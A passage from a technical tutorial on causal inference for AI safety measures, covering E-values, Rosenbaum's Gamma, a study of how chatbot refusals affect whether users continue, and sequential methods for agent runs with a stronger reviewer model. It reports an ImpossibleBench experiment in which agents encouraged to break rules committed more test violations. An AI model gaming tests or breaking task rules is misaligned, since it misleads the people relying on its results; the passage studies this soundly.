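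Confounding could also make the observed ratio too low. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) also gives an upper bound on the true ratio, which is the observed ratio multiplied by a second bounding factor. In this factor, R_A compares frequencies among unprompted tasks with those among prompted ones. The largest such ratio is 2.15, for the absence of framing (87.5% of unprompted tasks and 40.6% of prompted ones). The second factor is 1.56, so the true ratio is at most 1.36. The range between the two bounds includes the correct value of 0.50, but it also includes 1, which would mean no effect.

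The E-value condenses this into one number. It is the value that R_A and R_Y would both need, if they were equal, to explain away the whole observed effect. For an observed ratio R above 1, it is

R + √(R × (R − 1)).

The analyst first inverts a ratio below 1. Here 1/0.875 = 1.14, which gives an E-value of 1.55. If the prompt had no effect, at least one of the hidden confounder's two ratios would have to be 1.55 or more to produce the observed ratio. Explaining a stronger effect requires more confounding. For an observed ratio of 2.5, Ding and VanderWeele calculate that at least one of the two would have to be 4.44 or more.

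The "without assumptions" in their title applies to statements of that form, about how strong a confounder would need to be to change the answer. They point out that claiming the true confounder is no stronger than a given value is an assumption.

Counting safe responses instead of unsafe ones gives a ratio of 78.1/75.0 = 1.04 and an E-value of only 1.25, so the analyst has to express the suspected confounder's link with the outcome in the same terms as the ratio. If the estimate is an odds ratio from a logistic regression and at least 15% of responses are unsafe, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking its square root before applying the formula. In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) recommend also reporting an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. In the invented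 data, the interval for the ratio of unsafe responses runs from 0.76 to just over 1. Because this range includes 1, which means no effect, the second E-value is 1, and chance alone could explain the result.

### Gamma and omitted-variable bounds

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced Gamma (Γ), a measure that limits how strongly a hidden confounder can be linked to the action. Among tasks with the same recorded covariates, one task's odds of getting the prompt can be at most Γ times another's. When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. Γ doesn't limit how strongly the confounder is linked to the outcome, which makes the method conservative.

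To use it, the analyst pairs tasks that have the same covariates but received different actions. In the original invented log, the analyst can match each of the 800 unprompted high-risk tasks with a prompted one. In about 256 pairs only the prompted task has a safe response, and in about 96 only the unprompted one does. The analyst drops the other pairs, which are ties. If the prompt had no effect and there were no hidden confounding, the prompted task would have a 1/2 chance of being the safe one in each of the remaining 352 pairs. Hidden confounding of strength Γ could raise that chance to as much as Γ/(1 + Γ). The analyst raises Γ until 256 is no longer significantly more than the number of such pairs expected at that maximum chance. At Γ = 2, the expected number is at most 235, and 256 is still significantly more. The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ is about 2.2.

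Whether a Γ of 2.2 is reassuring depends on how people chose the action. In the version with hidden framing, the odds of getting the prompt are 95 to 5 for a framed high-risk task and 65 to 35 for an unframed one, so the framing alone corresponds to a Γ of about 10. Γ could easily exceed 2.2 when staff who can see danger in a text choose the action. It would be exactly 1 for a router that used only logged scores and a random number.

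Omitted-variable bounds suit analysts who use linear regression. They describe the hidden confounder by two shares of variation. R²_A is the share of the remaining variation in the action that it explains, after the recorded covariates. R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the safety label that it explains, after the covariates and the action. The bias in the regression's estimate then has size

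√( R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A) ) × s_Y / s_A,

where s_Y and s_A are the standard deviations of the label and the action after the same adjustments.

For the high-risk tasks in the hidden-framing data, the framing explains 14% of the variation in the action and 6% of the remaining variation in the labels. The ratio s_Y/s_A is 1.04, and the bias is 10.3 points. A regression that included the framing would estimate +13.5 points instead of +3.1. This is still below +20 because an ordinary regression gives little weight to framed tasks, nearly all of which got the prompt. Cinelli and colleagues describe newer versions of the bounds that apply to the average effect itself.

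The robustness value serves the same purpose as the E-value. It is the share of the residual variation in both the action and the outcome that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. In this example it is about 3%.

The analyst can judge whether 3% is a lot by comparing it with the variation that a recorded covariate explains. Cinelli and colleagues show an example in which an estimated effect would remain even with a hidden confounder twice as strong as the participant's sex. In the full invented log, risk level explains 50% of the variation in the action and 5% of the remaining variation in the labels. A hidden feature that mattered far less to the staff than risk level could therefore erase the estimated effect on high-risk tasks. The comparison assumes that the recorded covariates are a fair guide to the unrecorded ones, which is doubtful if the operator recorded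 only what was easy to measure.

### Confounding can hide an effect as well as create one

In the invented data, the E-value is small because hidden confounding conceals most of the prompt's benefit, so concluding that the prompt may have no effect would be a mistake. Ding and VanderWeele's formula also covers confounding that hides a benefit. For a prompt that halves the unsafe rate to appear to lower it by only an eighth, a confounder would need ratios of about 2.9 with both the action and the outcome, if the two ratios were equal.

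Cerulli suggests that an analyst might assume hidden confounders affect all actions similarly. If that were true, the errors would largely cancel in a comparison. Here they don't, because the estimated safe rate is far too high without the prompt and slightly too low with it.

Now suppose the prompt has no effect, and a pilot program for trusted customers gives it to 80% of the high-risk tasks without an adversarial framing and 50% of those with one. The unsafe rate is then 35.4% with the prompt and 48.6% without it.

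| Invented high-risk tasks | Observed unsafe ratio | E-value | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt halves the unsafe rate, and staff give it to dangerous-looking tasks | 0.875 | 1.55 | 0.50 |
| The prompt does nothing, and it goes mainly to trusted customers | 0.73 | 2.09 | 1.00 |

The useless prompt has the higher E-value. Knowing how each group was chosen would have helped an analyst more than knowing the E-values, because the selection method shows the likely direction of the bias.

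### The dispute over how to read E-values

According to Sjölander and Greenland, critics of the E-value agree that it only transforms the observed ratio and uses no information about the confounders. A perfectly randomized experiment with a ratio of 0.875 would also have an E-value of 1.55, even though it has no confounding.

Critics of E-values seem to disagree about how they mislead. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that a high E-value may offer little assurance, because dozens of weak confounders could together act like a strong one. Greenland argues that a low E-value can be too pessimistic, because unmeasured confounders are often related to measured ones, and adjusting for those removes part of the bias. MacLehose and colleagues go further and call E-values for unknown, unsuspected confounders "unwarranted paranoia".

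Sjölander and Greenland used the Swedish patients to show that both sides can be right. The unadjusted ratio of 1.24 was only 7% too high, and its E-value was 1.79. But the 14 confounders together had a ratio of at least 9.93 with painkiller use and 261 with the psychiatric diagnoses. Inserting those values into the bounding factor gives a lower bound of 0.13 for the true ratio, which is almost uninformative. By these measures, the confounding was far stronger than the E-value, yet the bias was small. The measures are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of confounder values, which few patients have.

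Text has the same property, since requests can differ in many small ways. Suppose ten independent hidden features are each present in 60% of prompted tasks and 50% of unprompted ones, and each multiplies the unsafe rate by 1.2, starting from 5%. Tasks with all ten features are then 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as common among prompted tasks as among unprompted ones, and their unsafe rate is 6.2 times that of tasks with none. These ratios give a bounding factor of 3.4, but the actual distortion is only a factor of 1.2. An analyst who considered the features one at a time would conclude that nothing comes near an E-value of 2, which is too confident in the method's terms. Correctly combining the ratios would instead lead the analyst to expect far more bias than there is.

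An E-value is of little use without a particular confounder to compare it with. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers name the unmeasured confounders they have in mind and compare the E-value with associations from earlier studies or among their own measured covariates. Even a good comparison covers only confounding and doesn't account for a judge whose errors depend on the action. Cinelli and colleagues list handling several biases at once as an open problem.

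Operators of language models have an advantage over epidemiologists here, because they can usually still read the texts. If someone suspects adversarial framing, a reviewer can take 100 prompted and 100 unprompted high-risk tasks from the log and count how many contain it. In the invented data, the reviewer would find it in about 59 of the prompted tasks and 12 or 13 of the unprompted ones, and could use the logged labels to estimate roughly how strongly it is associated with unsafe responses. It then makes more sense to record the framing for every task and adjust for it than to keep bounding its influence. Counting doesn't help with a confounder that was never in the text, such as a phone call warning staff about a particular customer.

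## A study of refusals in real chat logs

In *RAW*, Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics estimates from chat logs how refusals affect users. The estimate relies on the fact that when a model refuses a request on its own, a phone call to staff cannot have influenced the decision. The action is a refusal in the model's first response, and the outcome is whether the user then sends another message in the same conversation. The study is a useful example of handling unconfoundedness and overlap in real data, but it does not measure whether any response was safe.

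Experiments on this question are hard to run. An operator would have to let its model answer risky requests that it normally refuses, and companies that rent a model from a provider usually can't change how often it refuses. Switching providers would also change the quality, style, speed and cost of the responses. Kireyev's method needs only a log, and he estimates that labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

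### The sampler as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, something other than a researcher assigns the action almost at random. A model's sampler can do this whenever a prompt recurs. Kireyev gives the example of a request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotizes her cousin to act like a dog. It appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. Since the text was the same each time, differences between the users can't explain why one of them got an answer.

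Most prompts don't recur exactly, so the study also relies on similar ones. Its covariates are a 1,024-number embedding of the user's first message and a moderation score for that message's risk. Kireyev keeps only messages that score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there. He estimates the effect of refusal on the conversations that were refused (the effect on the treated). Unconfoundedness therefore has to hold only for what users would have done if the model had answered. Overlap requires that the model sometimes answered prompts like the ones it refused.

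### Nineteen groups and four estimates for each

The conversations come from two public logs. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that users had with 25 models on a free website. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from people who were given free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to be recorded. Kireyev uses a later, larger release of WildChat. He analyzes 15 models in 19 groups, each consisting of one model in one pool of conversations. Nine groups come from LMSYS, three from ordinary WildChat traffic and seven from a WildChat sample that contains only risky prompts.

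He makes four estimates for each group:

- Score matching pairs each refused conversation with an answered one whose moderation score is within 0.1.
- Text matching requires scores within 0.01 and similar embeddings (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 is the maximum).
- The main estimate is doubly robust, with cross-fitting, and uses every conversation in the risky range.
- The trimmed estimate is the same, but without conversations whose estimated propensity is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

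A group counts as precise enough if it has at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100, and a 95% interval no wider than 12 points. Thirteen groups pass. Of the six that fail, five have too few refusals and one, Llama-2-13b-chat, has an interval 23 points wide.

These rules are more lenient than they look. Kireyev checks the width of the interval as if all conversations were independent. Once he allows for users who appear repeatedly, four of the 13 intervals are wider than 12 points. He also calculates the effective sample size for the refused conversations, but the answered conversations are the ones with unequal weights here, so theirs would be a better guide to precision.

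### What happened after a refusal

The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the share of users who write again. The last column is the AUC of the propensity model.

| Group | Main estimate (95% interval) | Trimmed | Text matching | Score matching | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LMSYS** | | | | | |
| Llama 13B (base model) | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | +0.1 | +1.5 | −4.1 | 0.62 |
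| Vicuna 13B | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −10.0 | −1.6 | −19.2 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 33B | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −10.4 | −12.8 | −32.8 | 0.87 |
| Koala 13B | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | −3.5 | −10.6 | −16.0 | 0.77 |
| **WildChat, ordinary traffic** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −7.0 | −8.0 | −7.6 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | +0.3 | −1.5 | −13.1 | 0.89 |
| **WildChat, risky prompts only** | | | | | |
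| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | +9.5 | +7.0 | +6.1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −3.8 | −2.1 | −6.4 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | −4.8 | −6.2 | −14.1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | −0.2 | −0.1 | −2.1 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −14.8 | −30.6 | −14.7 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −14.4 | −11.9 | −15.3 | 0.90 |
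| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −10.8 | −3.8 | −18.9 | 0.92 |

In seven groups, users were less likely to write again after a refusal, by 2.9 to 17.4 points. In the other six, the effect is not distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for the prompt changed the estimate a lot in some groups. For Koala, the raw gap between refused and answered conversations is −21 points, while the main estimate is −3.1. Kireyev explains that people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model does, so the raw gap includes differences that come from the prompts and not from the refusals.

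Accounting for repeated users also changes the results substantially. If all conversations are treated as independent, nine groups show a significant fall and GPT-3.5 Turbo shows a significant rise. Grouping the conversations by user makes the standard error for GPT-3.5 Turbo more than six times as large, and the rise is no longer significant. LMSYS has no user identifiers, so Kireyev groups its conversations by near-duplicate prompts, which probably accounts for only part of the dependence.

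The results also depend somewhat on which classifier labels the refusals. When everything is relabelled with a different classifier, six of the seven significant falls remain, but Vicuna 13B's estimate shrinks from −7.1 to −1.8 points and its interval includes zero.

### Small effects where few users continue

An effect in percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing what share of users would have continued after an answer. Readers can work out that share from the limits Kireyev calculates for labelling errors.

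| Group | Would have written again after an answer | Change after a refusal | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 34% | −17.4 points | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | about 27% | −13.4 points | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | about 31% | −9.8 points | 32% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary traffic | about 18% | −7.6 points | 42% |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts only | about 10% | −2.9 points | 29% |
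| GPT-4.1 mini, risky prompts only | under 2% | −0.2 points | 13% |

GPT-4.1 mini has the narrowest interval in the study, but hardly any of its users would have written again even without a refusal, so a refusal could not have lowered that share by more than 2 points. Kireyev also notes that the effect shrinks across the three GPT-4 releases. The relative effect is almost the same for the first two, however, and the intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the whole trend.

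Some of these users may be scripts. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found huge numbers of WildChat prompts that follow identical templates, for tasks such as translation. They excluded data from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis to avoid most of this traffic, but the GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini groups come mostly or entirely from those later months. A script that sends one message per conversation won't send a second whether or not the model refuses, so a large share of scripts would pull the estimated effect towards zero. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users resemble the most active users of a mainstream chatbot. They warn that hashed IP addresses, the only user identifiers in WildChat, are unreliable.

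### Overlap in the refusal data

The AUC is at least 0.87 in ten of the 13 groups, so the text of a prompt usually predicts fairly well whether the model will refuse it. This means that many refused prompts have few close counterparts that the model answered. Refusals could still be partly random, since a model that refuses some prompts 40% of the time and others 1% of the time would also produce a high AUC.

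Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and nearly half of them had estimated propensities above 0.9. The main estimate is −24.5 points and the trimmed one is −18.0, because the main estimate relies on extrapolation for prompts that the model almost always refused. For Claude-1, another excluded group, trimming halves the estimate from −25.1 to −12.6. Kireyev points out that the models whose refusals an operator would most like to study may have the least usable evidence in their logs.

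*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt five times per model at temperature 1.0. Depending on the model, 12.6% to 23.6% of the prompts got responses with different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance), although some of the differences were errors by the judge. Over 20 runs of one model, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. If deployed models behave similarly, sampling will rarely vary the response to the requests that worry operators most, so it provides a natural experiment mainly for borderline ones.

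### What the Gamma values protect

Kireyev uses Rosenbaum's Γ to measure how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each matched comparison. He treats a Γ of 3 as strong, and six of the 13 groups exceed it under at least one kind of matching. The highest value is 6.34, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

Two of the six are weaker evidence than they appear. GPT-4o mini on ordinary traffic has a Γ of 4.94, but that value comes from score matching, which estimates an effect of −13.1 points. The main estimate, which also adjusts for the text, is −1.0 points and not distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for a confounder that Kireyev had already measured therefore removed nearly all of an effect that looked very robust. Koala's Γ of 3.13 also comes from score matching, and adjusting for the text shrinks its estimate from −16.0 to −3.1 points.

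Score matching can pair prompts that have almost nothing in common. One pair consists of a refused request for Python code to destroy the world and an answered medical exam question about a facial nerve, with nearly the same moderation scores. In pairs like this, a hidden feature could easily change the odds of refusal by more than a factor of five.

### Near-identical prompts can differ where it matters

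When the full input, the model version and the settings are all the same, only the sampler can make responses vary. When prompts are merely similar, the differences between them could also change the response. One of Kireyev's matched pairs has a cosine similarity of 0.90. Both prompts ask for an abusive remark, but one is for cursing at neighbors and the other for destroying someone's house. The model refused only the first. That could be chance, or the model might refuse the first nearly every time and the second hardly ever.

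*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that paraphrasing a prompt had a statistically significant effect on refusals, although the choice of model and the task mattered more. Users who have learned which wordings avoid refusals may also be more persistent in general, which would make wording a confounder.

The embedding can also leave out the end of a long prompt. Kireyev computed the embeddings with Mixedbread's *mxbai embed large v1*, which he ran through Ollama, a program for running models locally. Mixedbread suggests a limit of 512 tokens, as does Ollama's *mxbai-embed-large* page, and longer texts may be cut off. Two long role-play prompts with the same opening but different requests at the end could therefore have identical embeddings. Their moderation scores might still differ, but each score is only one number.

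Missing settings are a further problem for LMSYS. Users could change the temperature with a slider, but the log doesn't include their choices. WildChat's log does include the temperature, which was 1.0 in at least 99.6% of each group's conversations. Zheng and colleagues also list no field for the LMSYS website's interface, although some interfaces showed responses from two models side by side. Kireyev says he used only direct chats, but it's unclear how he identified them. If any side-by-side conversations remained, a user refused by one model might have continued because the other had answered.

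Comparing the four estimates can't settle any of this. The main estimates differ from the trimmed ones by a median of 1.0 points and from the text-matched ones by a median of 1.2, which is good evidence that the results don't depend much on the statistical model. But all four assume that the recorded covariates are sufficient, as Kireyev acknowledges, so they can be close to each other and still wrong, like the three estimators in the invented data with hidden framing.

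### Users who ask again

Many people in these logs sent the same request more than once. In the three largest groups of risky WildChat prompts, both prompts came from the same IP address in 77% to 84% of the text-matched pairs. This violates the assumption of no interference, since a refusal in one conversation can lead the user to start the next.

It also makes the outcome ambiguous. Suppose someone sends a prompt, gets a refusal, opens a new conversation, gets refused again, and then gets an answer on the third attempt and continues. The log has two refused conversations that ended and one answered conversation that went on, which makes refusals appear to drive people away even though this person kept using the service. Pairing conversations from different users doesn't solve the problem, because the two abandoned conversations still count as departures. A better outcome would be whether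 the user sends the service another message within, say, an hour, which an analyst could roughly estimate from WildChat's timestamps and IP addresses.

Users can also retry inside a conversation, which has the opposite effect on the results. After GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, 41% of the next messages were empty. An empty message makes the model respond again. When Kireyev checked some of these conversations, the model had often then produced what it had just refused. He counts an empty message as writing again, which helps explain this group's positive estimate. When he paired only conversations from different users, the text-matched estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9 points.

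### What re-running the exact prompts could establish

An analyst could check much of the argument by sending each stored prompt to the same model version many times with the original settings. The share of refusals would directly estimate that prompt's propensity, and if the estimate were accurate enough, the analyst wouldn't need the embedding. Given the full input, whether the model refuses depends only on random sampling, so conversations with the same true propensity are comparable even if their prompts are about different things.

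The hypnosis prompt shows how much this could matter. Nine of its ten conversations ended in refusal. Kireyev's model estimated a propensity of 0.559 for one of the refused conversations and 0.497 for the answered one, although the text was the same. The answered conversation would get a weight of about 1 at a propensity of 0.497 and 9 at 0.9. Ten conversations are too few to determine the true propensity, and one example may not be typical, but replaying the prompt a hundred times would show which weight is closer.

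Replays would also show how many refused prompts the model sometimes answers, and only those prompts contribute to the natural experiment. Detecting rare answers requires many runs, since a prompt that the model answers 2% of the time has a 67% chance of being refused in all 20 attempts. As in the earlier replay check, a clear difference between the refusal rate in the replays and the overall rate in the log would mean that the model, the settings or the input had changed.

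The users' reactions would still have to come from the log, so the problem of repeated requests would remain. There is also little time left to run the OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the three dated GPT-4 versions in the study as already shut down, and OpenAI plans to shut down the study's versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini in January 2027. Anyone with the weights can still run open models such as Vicuna, but their conversations come from the log that didn't record the temperature.

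### If the outcome were a safety label

Because the refusal is the first response, a safety analysis would need a later outcome, such as whether the user obtains unsafe content within the next day. The analysis should include all users, including those who stop writing.

Looking only at users who continue would be misleading, because refusals change who continues. Among those who wrote a non-empty message after a refusal, 19.5% tried a jailbreak or otherwise escalated, compared with 6.5% after an answer. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people would continue after an answer, and two of them would try a jailbreak. After a refusal, only ten would continue, but the same two would try a jailbreak. The rate among those who continue would triple, from 6.7% to 20%, even though the refusal caused no additional attempts.

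Wording that the embedding misses would probably cause more bias if the outcome were the safety of a later response. In Kireyev's study, a missed jailbreak phrase is a confounder only if it is related to how persistent the user is. With a safety outcome, the phrase can affect the later response directly, because it is still in the conversation. When such phrases make a model less likely to refuse, the answered conversations contain more of them, and refusals look more protective than they are.

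## When actions follow one another in conversations and agent runs

An operator often acts more than once in the same conversation. It might add a safety prompt at the start, switch to another model after a worrying message and refuse a request three turns later. Agents give it more opportunities to act, because it can review or block each tool call. Each action can change what the user or the agent does next, which affects the operator's next action. The unit of analysis is then a run, meaning a whole conversation or an agent's whole series of steps, and the outcome Y is one safety label for the run.

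### The two assumptions at every step

Let Aₜ be the action at step t and Hₜ the history recorded just before it. The history includes the original covariates, all earlier actions, and everything that the user, the model and its tools have produced so far. A path a = (a₁, a₂, …) is a fixed series of actions, and Y(a) is the label the run would end with if the operator followed that path. Sequential unconfoundedness requires, at every step,

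Y(a) ⊥ Aₜ | Hₜ

among runs that have followed the path up to that point. The same must hold for the states that the run would pass through later. Sequential overlap requires

P(Aₜ = aₜ | Hₜ) > 0

for every history that can arise on the path. With only one step, these are the assumptions for a single action. If staff react to an unlogged complaint at just one step, that can bias the estimate for the whole run.

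The history doesn't have to contain everything about the user, though. Jin and Syrgkanis had to exclude conversations from their theorem because users' hidden traits shape the follow-up messages. Here those traits don't cause confounding as long as they influence the operator's actions only through logged messages. This condition holds when software chooses the actions using only those messages, but not when users switch models themselves partway through a conversation.

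### A state that is both a result and a cause

Suppose an operator runs an agent 10,000 times, and a coin flip decides whether each run starts with a safety prompt. Halfway through each run, the agent may be in a risky state because it has picked up passwords it doesn't need. Software then picks some runs at random, with a higher probability for risky ones, and a stronger model reviews the agent's last tool call in those runs before it takes effect.

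| Invented data | Ordinary state | Risky state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this state without the prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of this state with the prompt | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a review | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Safe-response probability without a review | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Safe-response probability with a review | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The operator wants to compare always using both the prompt and the review with never using either. The state confounds the review's effect on safety, since risky runs get more reviews and are less safe, so the analyst has to account for it. But the prompt also affects the state, and it improves safety only by making the risky state less common, so ordinary adjustment for the state would remove that benefit from the estimate.

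The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986, solves this problem by using the state in two separate places. For a first action a₁, a state L and a second action a₂, it is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σₗ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) × E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂].

It works for the following reasons:

1. The prompt is random, so the runs that got it show how often each state would occur if every run got it.
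2. Among runs with the same prompt setting and the same state, the review is random too. The reviewed runs therefore show how safe all runs in that group would be with a review.
3. Averaging these safe rates over the states, with the frequencies from step 1, gives the safe rate for the whole path.

With both actions, the result is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 93.6%. With neither, it is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 72.5%. The effect is +21.1 percentage points.

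In the raw comparison, 88.5% of the runs with both actions are safe, compared with 86.0% of those with neither, a difference of only 2.5 points. The prompt makes the risky state less common, but the software's choice of which runs to review more than offsets this. Half of the runs with both actions are in the risky state, compared with a fifth of those with neither.

If the analyst treats the state as an ordinary covariate, the estimate is +11.8 points. Runs with both actions are 2 points safer than runs with neither in the ordinary state and 30 points safer in the risky state, and 35% of all runs are in the risky state, so the average is 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 30. This is the effect of the review alone, because comparing runs in the same state removes the prompt's whole contribution.

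Weighting also gives the right answer. As with a single action, each run's weight is one over the probability of the actions taken in it, but that probability is now the product of the probabilities at each step.

| Invented data | Runs | Weight | Safe responses | Safe responses × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and review, ordinary | 800 | 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 | 776 | 7,760 |
| Prompt and review, risky | 800 | 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 | 640 | 1,600 |
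| Neither, ordinary | 2,000 | 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 | 1,900 | 4,750 |
| Neither, risky | 500 | 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 | 250 | 2,500 |

The totals are 9,360 and 7,250 out of 10,000. Weighting is often more practical for text because the analyst doesn't need to predict which messages or tool outputs would follow each action.

Both methods can also evaluate rules that depend on the state. Using the prompt every time and reviewing only risky runs would make 92.0% of responses safe. This is almost as good as reviewing every run, and it needs only a fifth of the reviews.

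Adjusting for the state can hide a prompt's effect, and it can also make a harmless prompt look harmful. Suppose 20% of the runs contain a planted attack that always leads to the risky state, and the prompt prevents that state in all other runs. All risky runs with the prompt then contain an attack, compared with, say, 40% of those without it. If unreviewed risky runs are safe 35% of the time with an attack and 60% without one, the safe rate among unreviewed risky runs is 35% with the prompt and 50% without it, even though the prompt made no run less safe. The g-formula still works if the analyst calculates the safe rates separately for runs with and without the prompt, even if the log doesn't show which runs contained an attack.

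### Few runs follow any one path

If an operator makes ten yes-or-no choices in each run, each at random with equal probability, only about 10 of 10,000 runs follow any given path. If the true safe rate on that path is 90%, the standard error of the estimated rate is almost 10 percentage points. With twenty choices, the log would probably contain no run that follows a given path, even though overlap holds at every step.

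An even split is therefore a poor choice for an operator who wants to evaluate rules that seldom act. If each action has a probability of 10% instead, about 3,490 of the 10,000 runs contain no action, and about 390 contain an action at one particular step and none elsewhere.

Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, describes methods that weight each state by how much more or less often it would occur under the new rule than it did in the log, instead of multiplying probabilities over the whole path. This helps when different paths lead to the same few states, but the recorded state then has to contain everything from the past that still matters, and a short summary of a long conversation might leave some of that out.

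Many questions also don't require a complete path. To estimate the effect of one action while later actions continue as they did in the log, the analyst can use every run that reached that step. But the estimated effect then depends on those later actions. In the invented data, the prompt improves safety by 13.5 points if no reviews follow, by 6.4 if reviews follow as they did in the log, and by 5.1 if every run gets a review. The prompt helps less when a review follows because the review would have caught many of the same problems.

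### Randomizing when to intervene

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) intervened at random in agent runs, with probability one half at every eligible step, so sequential unconfoundedness and overlap hold by design. They estimated three kinds of effect: that of one intervention when later ones are still random, that of one intervention with none afterwards, and that of a complete intervention rule compared with never intervening.

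The last two are harder to estimate because few runs follow the required path. Sawarni and colleagues use structural nested mean models, which describe how much an intervention adds to the final outcome given some features of the history. To estimate effects without later interventions, the method works backwards:

1. Estimate how much interventions in the last phase of a run add, by comparing steps with and without them.
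2. Subtract the estimated contribution of those interventions from the outcome of each run that had them.
3. Use the corrected outcomes to estimate the effects in the phase before, and continue back to the start.

In the invented data, an analyst would subtract 2 points from the outcome of each reviewed ordinary run and 30 from the outcome of each reviewed risky run. Comparing the corrected outcomes with and without the prompt then gives the prompt's effect without reviews, +13.5 points. This method uses all 10,000 runs, but it works only if the model of the effects is right.

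The main test used a GPT-5 nano agent in τ-bench Retail, a simulation of online customer support. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed about half of the agent's proposed tool calls and could approve them, replace them or suggest a question for the customer. Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 randomized runs to estimate the gain from nine rules, such as reviewing every call that looks up an order. They then tested each rule directly in 456 new runs.

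All nine gains were positive by both methods, and eight of the nine direct estimates fell inside the intervals from the randomized runs. This agreement is encouraging, but with 456 runs per rule, a direct estimate could be off by about 6 points, and the outcome measured was task success rather than safety.

One experiment with a safety outcome used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems in which some of the tests contradict each other. The agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, had up to six attempts and was not allowed to edit the tests. After each of the first five failures, it received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules. Over 1,218 runs, Sawarni and colleagues estimated how much the note encouraging rule-breaking increased detected violations.

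| When the note arrived | Increase in violations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 points (0.6 to 6.1) |
| After the fifth failure | 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) |
| With under half of the tests passing | 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| With at least 80% but not all passing | 5.7 points (2.3 to 9.2) |

The estimates for the first and fifth failures don't establish that agents become easier to corrupt when they have few attempts left. Their intervals overlap, and a run reaches the fifth failure only if the agent hasn't yet solved the problem, reported the contradiction or broken a rule. Each estimate is valid for the runs that reached that point, but the difference between them could be due to which runs lasted that long rather than how many attempts were left.

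Testing many kinds of step also creates false positives. In a third test, on a simulated phone, reviewing calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised the score by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). These calls were one of 49 overlapping groups of tool calls, and Sawarni and colleagues didn't correct the intervals for multiple comparisons. They suggest confirming such findings in a new experiment planned in advance.

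### When an agent's own sampling provides the randomness

An analyst may also want to know whether one of the agent's own steps, such as opening a particular file, changed the result. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats each step as the action and argues that the sampler's randomness is enough for sequential unconfoundedness. The argument is similar to the one in the study of refusals in chat logs, but it applies at every step of a run.

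They assume that the log determines everything the agent sees, that the sampler's random draws are independent of each other and of everything else, and that the environment responds to a repeated step in the same way. The proof has four steps:

1. Given the history, the agent's input is fixed, so only the sampler's current draw can change the next step.
2. That draw is independent of how difficult the task is and of all later draws.
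3. Once the history and the next step are fixed, the final outcome depends only on later randomness. The step is therefore independent of the potential outcomes.
4. By consistency, the average outcome among runs that took the step equals the average outcome if the agent were made to take it.

He and colleagues contrast this with epidemiology, where the main difficulty is recording everything that influenced each treatment. With a complete agent log, this takes almost no extra work, but overlap isn't guaranteed. They restarted an agent several times from each of ten points in three runs. At five of the points, the agent took the same kind of step every time, so an analyst would have no alternative to compare it with. Overlap could be present at one point in a run and absent at another.

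They call this 50% an upper bound on how often overlap holds, but they used only four to six restarts per point. If an alternative step has a probability of 10%, six restarts miss it 53% of the time. Some of the five points may therefore have had weak overlap that the restarts missed. Where every restart gave the same step, He and colleagues replaced it with another one, executed the replacement and let the agent continue. This estimates the effect of changing the step, but the agent might never have chosen the replacement.

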